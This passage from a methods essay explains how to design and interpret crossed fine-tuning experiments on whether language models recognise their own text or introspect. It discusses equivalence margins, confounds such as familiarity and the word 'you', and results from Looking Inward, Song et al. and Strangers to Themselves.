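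Researchers have to fix the margin before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, they could see an interval of −0.04 to 0.10, choose a margin of 0.12 and declare the arms equal. *Strangers to Themselves* fixed its margin before scoring the test data. The margin was a correlation of 0.05, one fifth of the score its best method of questioning models had reached on separate tuning data. Taking one fifth of the median rise of 0.25 that St. Amand and colleagues found on their pairwise quality question would also give a margin of 0.05 here.

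*Strangers to Themselves* also specified in advance which conclusion each kind of interval would allow. When it compared questions about the model itself with questions about AI agents in general, the difference in correlation was −0.03 (95 percent interval −0.10 to +0.03). The upper end is below the margin, which rules out a meaningful advantage for self-questions, but the lower end is too far from zero to claim equality. The difference between the self-reports of frontier and smaller models was +0.02 (interval −0.12 to +0.17). The paper describes this as a null result, not as evidence of equivalence.

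For a given learner and target, running more seeds reduces only the uncertainty from the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. Fifty seeds with Gemini as the target would give a precise answer about Gemini but no information about whether Llama would give the same result. The number of learners and targets limits how precise a general claim can be. With six models in each group, *Strangers to Themselves* could not test a margin much below 0.04.

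Researchers who test three unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent level have about a 14 percent chance of finding at least one difference where none exists. They should therefore choose the main outcome beforehand or use a stricter threshold for each outcome.

### Training each model on the other

Some models change more than others under any training, and some target models have a style that is easier to learn. A crossed design controls for both differences. Researchers train each of two models, A and B, to recognise A's text in one run and B's text in another. In every run, they measure the same outcome, such as the change in preference for the target's text.

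Let *a* stand for how much a given learner shifts in general, *t* for how much a given target raises the shift in any learner, and *s* for the extra shift when a learner is its own target. The four expected shifts, apart from a constant and random noise, are:

- A on A: *a*(A) + *t*(A) + *s*(A)
- A on B: *a*(A) + *t*(B)
- B on B: *a*(B) + *t*(B) + *s*(B)
- B on A: *a*(B) + *t*(A)

Subtracting within each learner removes *a*:

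(A on A) − (A on B) = *t*(A) − *t*(B) + *s*(A)

(B on B) − (B on A) = *t*(B) − *t*(A) + *s*(B)

The target terms have opposite signs in the two lines, so averaging the lines cancels them and leaves [*s*(A) + *s*(B)]/2, the average self-specific effect.

Suppose the four shifts are 0.30 for A on A, 0.24 for A on B, 0.18 for B on B and 0.20 for B on A. Subtracting each model's shift on the other's text from its shift on its own gives an estimated effect of 0.06 for A and −0.02 for B, which average 0.02. The estimates differ because A's text was the more effective target for both models.

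St. Amand and colleagues used a design close to this one. If we treat their reversed-label runs as the other-model runs, even though the question contains the word "you", the differences in rank shift are −0.38 places for GPT-OSS and +0.12 for Qwen, which average −0.13. The cancellation is only approximate, because Qwen's other-model target was GPT-OSS 120B, while the GPT-OSS model that was fine-tuned was the 20B version.

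Crossing removes only general differences. If A finds B's text unusually easy to learn because A's developer trained it on B's output, the effect appears in only one of the four runs and doesn't cancel. The effects of anything that always accompanies a model's own text, such as familiarity, don't cancel either. With only two models, the design cannot separate these effects from *s*. Four models give sixteen combinations of learner and target, twelve of them between different models. The spread among those twelve shows how much pairings vary for reasons unrelated to the self. Five seeds for each combination would mean 80 training runs.

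### *Looking Inward* and later replies

*Looking Inward*, from October 2024, is the best-known use of crossed training, though it studied prediction of behaviour rather than recognition of text. A training question might give a model the start of a sentence and ask what the second character of its continuation would be. The correct answer came from running the model on the sentence. Each model trained on about 30,000 such examples, either about its own behaviour or about another model's, and then predicted behaviour on kinds of task left out of the training.

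| Model making the prediction | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The average self-specific effect in this table is just under 15 percentage points, whether one compares the two learners on each target or the two targets for each learner. GPT-4o predicted Llama less well than Llama predicted itself, although GPT-4o was the more capable model in general. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples. The researchers concluded that the models had privileged access to facts about themselves, possibly because a model can internally compute what it would say and then report a property of that response.

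In a further test, they changed the self-predicting GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. Without further training in self-prediction, it then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4 percent accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7 percent. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour should have predicted the old behaviour more accurately.

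But the advantage did not extend to every behaviour. In predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer after a user challenged it, Llama reached 74.5 percent accuracy and GPT-4o reached 76.5 percent. For GPT-3.5, the self-prediction advantage was only 0.8 points. Models also failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. A self-specific effect on one outcome is therefore weak evidence for an effect on another, so a study of self-recognition training has to apply the control to each outcome separately.

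Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a self-advantage may reflect differences between the models rather than introspection. Any model resembles itself more than it does another model. If resemblance alone makes prediction easier, each model will predict itself best, even in a crossed design. They therefore argue for comparing a model with a very similar one.

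One study tested 21 open models without further training. For pairs of sentences that differed slightly in grammar, it measured which sentence each model found more probable, and by how much. It also asked each model directly which sentence was better English. Some of the models differed only in the random seed used in training. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should track those probabilities more closely than they track the probabilities of a model that differs only in seed.

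A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than those of its seed twins. They tracked only unrelated models' probabilities significantly less well, and the difference in correlation was just 0.03. After accounting for how similar two models' probabilities were, Song and colleagues found that the match between a model and itself was slightly weaker than expected. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. These results don't refute *Looking Inward*, where most of the self-prediction ability appeared only after fine-tuning, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might produce a positive result. But their objection still applies to the design of *Looking Inward*, which had no near-twins.

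*Strangers to Themselves* crossed six models in a different way. Each model read records of its own past behaviour and that of the other five, and used each record to predict how the model it described would behave in new situations. Predictions correlated with behaviour at +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another's, so the models predicted no better from their own records than from others'.

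Another of its comparisons initially seemed to show self-knowledge. Models saw exam questions and predicted a named model's score. Their predictions correlated with the named model's results at +0.41 when the name was their own and +0.21 when it was another model's. But predictions about other models correlated more strongly with the predicting model's own results (+0.28) than with the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question apparently led a model to answer it in its own way, which affected its prediction whichever model was named. On the test data, the apparent advantage shrank to almost nothing.

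The same could happen after training on another model's text. A learner trained to identify Gemini's summaries might tend to choose its own when Gemini's are hard to recognise. Researchers can check for this by pairing the learner's summaries with a third model's and asking the learner, "Which did Gemini write?"

*Strangers to Themselves* used the method from *Looking Inward* of training models to predict the next response. That training also improved Llama's self-reports about demographic bias, but only because Llama's behaviour had become more typical of other models. The smaller crossed experiment with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, described earlier, found no self-advantage.

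### Equal shifts with a misleading cause

Equal shifts of zero may mean only that the training was too weak. St. Amand and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high as the one Tagade and colleagues used for their open models, and repeated their examples many more times, so a null result under the weaker settings might not hold under the stronger ones. A study can address this by reporting recognition accuracy on unseen articles in both arms and repeating any null result with more training. For identity answers, an arm trained on direct statements such as "I am Gemini" shows whether the test can detect a change.

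A ceiling effect can hide a difference between the two arms. If the learner already chooses its own text 90 percent of the time, both arms might raise this to about 100 percent and appear to have had the same effect. The probabilities behind those choices can still differ. A probability of 0.98 for its own text corresponds to log-odds of 3.9, while 0.999 corresponds to 6.9. Researchers should record these probabilities and include some pairs on which the untrained learner is undecided.

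Equal shifts also mean little if the control included the learner's own text, as the named-opponent arm does. If self-preference rises less in an arm that uses only text the learner didn't write, the learner's own text contributed to the shift in the named-opponent arm.

Related models cause a subtler version of this, because their styles overlap with the learner's. Song and colleagues' work suggests measuring the overlap as well as trying to avoid it. Researchers could train the learner on several targets, from a near-twin to an unrelated model, and fit this equation to the results:

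shift = constant + *b* × similarity to the learner + *c* × [target is the learner]

The last term is 1 when the learner is its own target and 0 otherwise. If the shift grows steadily with similarity and the learner's own result falls on the same line, *c* is zero and being the author adds nothing beyond having a similar style. A developer could make the near-twin by repeating the last stage of the learner's training with a different seed. The near-twin would be a poor choice as the only control, because equal shifts could come from the style the two models share. But at the end of a series it is the most demanding comparison available, and a larger shift for the learner's own text would be hard to attribute to style, quality or familiarity.

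Finally, two different causes may happen to have effects of the same size. Suppose practice at telling authors apart raises preference for the target's text by 0.15 in both arms. A stronger link between "you" and Qwen's style adds 0.10 in the self-recognition arm, and Gemini's reputation adds 0.10 in the other. Both totals are 0.25, so an equivalence test would pass with enough seeds. Replacing "Gemini" with "Model K" would lower the second total to 0.15 and reveal the difference. Using several targets with different reputations would also help, since the two effects are unlikely to match every time.

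### Unequal shifts with a misleading cause

A larger shift in the self-recognition arm may only mean that its task was easier. Comparing the arms at the same accuracy tests this. The crossed design helps when one target is easier for every learner, but not when each learner finds its own text easiest.

Familiarity is harder to remove. Besides balancing the pairs for predictability, researchers can also train the learner to recognise another model whose text is about as predictable to the learner as its own. If this produces the same shift as training the learner to recognise its own text, predictability is enough to explain the shift.

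The word "you" creates a problem that can be solved more completely. The two main arms differ in wording as well as target, but the named-self arm and the reversed-label arm with only outside texts fill in the missing combinations. These are invented shifts in preference for the target's text:

| Target | The question says "you" | The question names the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (the learner) | 0.25 | 0.12 |
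| Gemini | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The basic comparison, 0.25 against 0.10, gives an effect of 0.15. Changing only the target makes a difference of 0.05 with "you" and 0.02 with a name, or 0.035 on average. Changing only the wording makes a difference of 0.13 for Qwen's text and 0.10 for Gemini's, or 0.115 on average. The two averages add up to 0.15, so more than three quarters of the apparent self-specific effect came from the word "you". In this example, claiming a text would have an effect, but a false claim would have nearly as large an effect as a true one.

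The wording of the rest of the message needs the same care. In *Strangers to Themselves*, asking about the model itself instead of AI agents in general lowered the correlation by 0.08 when the description before the question addressed the model as "you". The difference was only 0.01 when the description used the third person throughout.

### What each pattern permits

In the table below, "equal" means the interval for the difference lies inside a margin fixed in advance, and "larger" means the whole interval lies above that margin. In every row except the first, both arms have learned to recognise their targets about equally well on new articles.

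| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| One or both arms failed to learn the task | None about the self; repeat with stronger training |
| The interval includes zero and extends beyond the margin | Neither a difference nor equality; more runs needed |
| The interval excludes zero but lies inside the margin | A real difference, too small to matter by the standard chosen |
| No shift in either arm, though the test can detect one | Training of this kind and strength does not change the outcome |
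| Preference for the learner's own text rises equally in both arms | The learner's own text is not needed as the target; a general skill or a shared habit is enough |
| Preference for each arm's own target rises equally, and the learner's text does not rise in the other-model arm | Preference follows the trained answer |
| Both measures of self-preference show a larger shift in the self-recognition arm, but only when the question says "you" | Claiming the text matters; run the arm that claims outside text to see whether the claim has to be true |
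| Both measures show a larger shift with either wording, in crossed pairs and at equal accuracy | A self-specific effect, though familiarity may still explain it |
| The previous result also holds against a near-twin and against equally predictable text | Strong evidence of a self-specific effect on preference |
| Self-preference rises equally on both measures, but identity answers change only in the self-recognition arm | Separate causes are likely; the change in identity does not explain the change in preference |
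| Self-reports change only in the self-recognition arm, while behaviour stays the same | A change in self-description; it counts as better self-knowledge only if the reports became more accurate |
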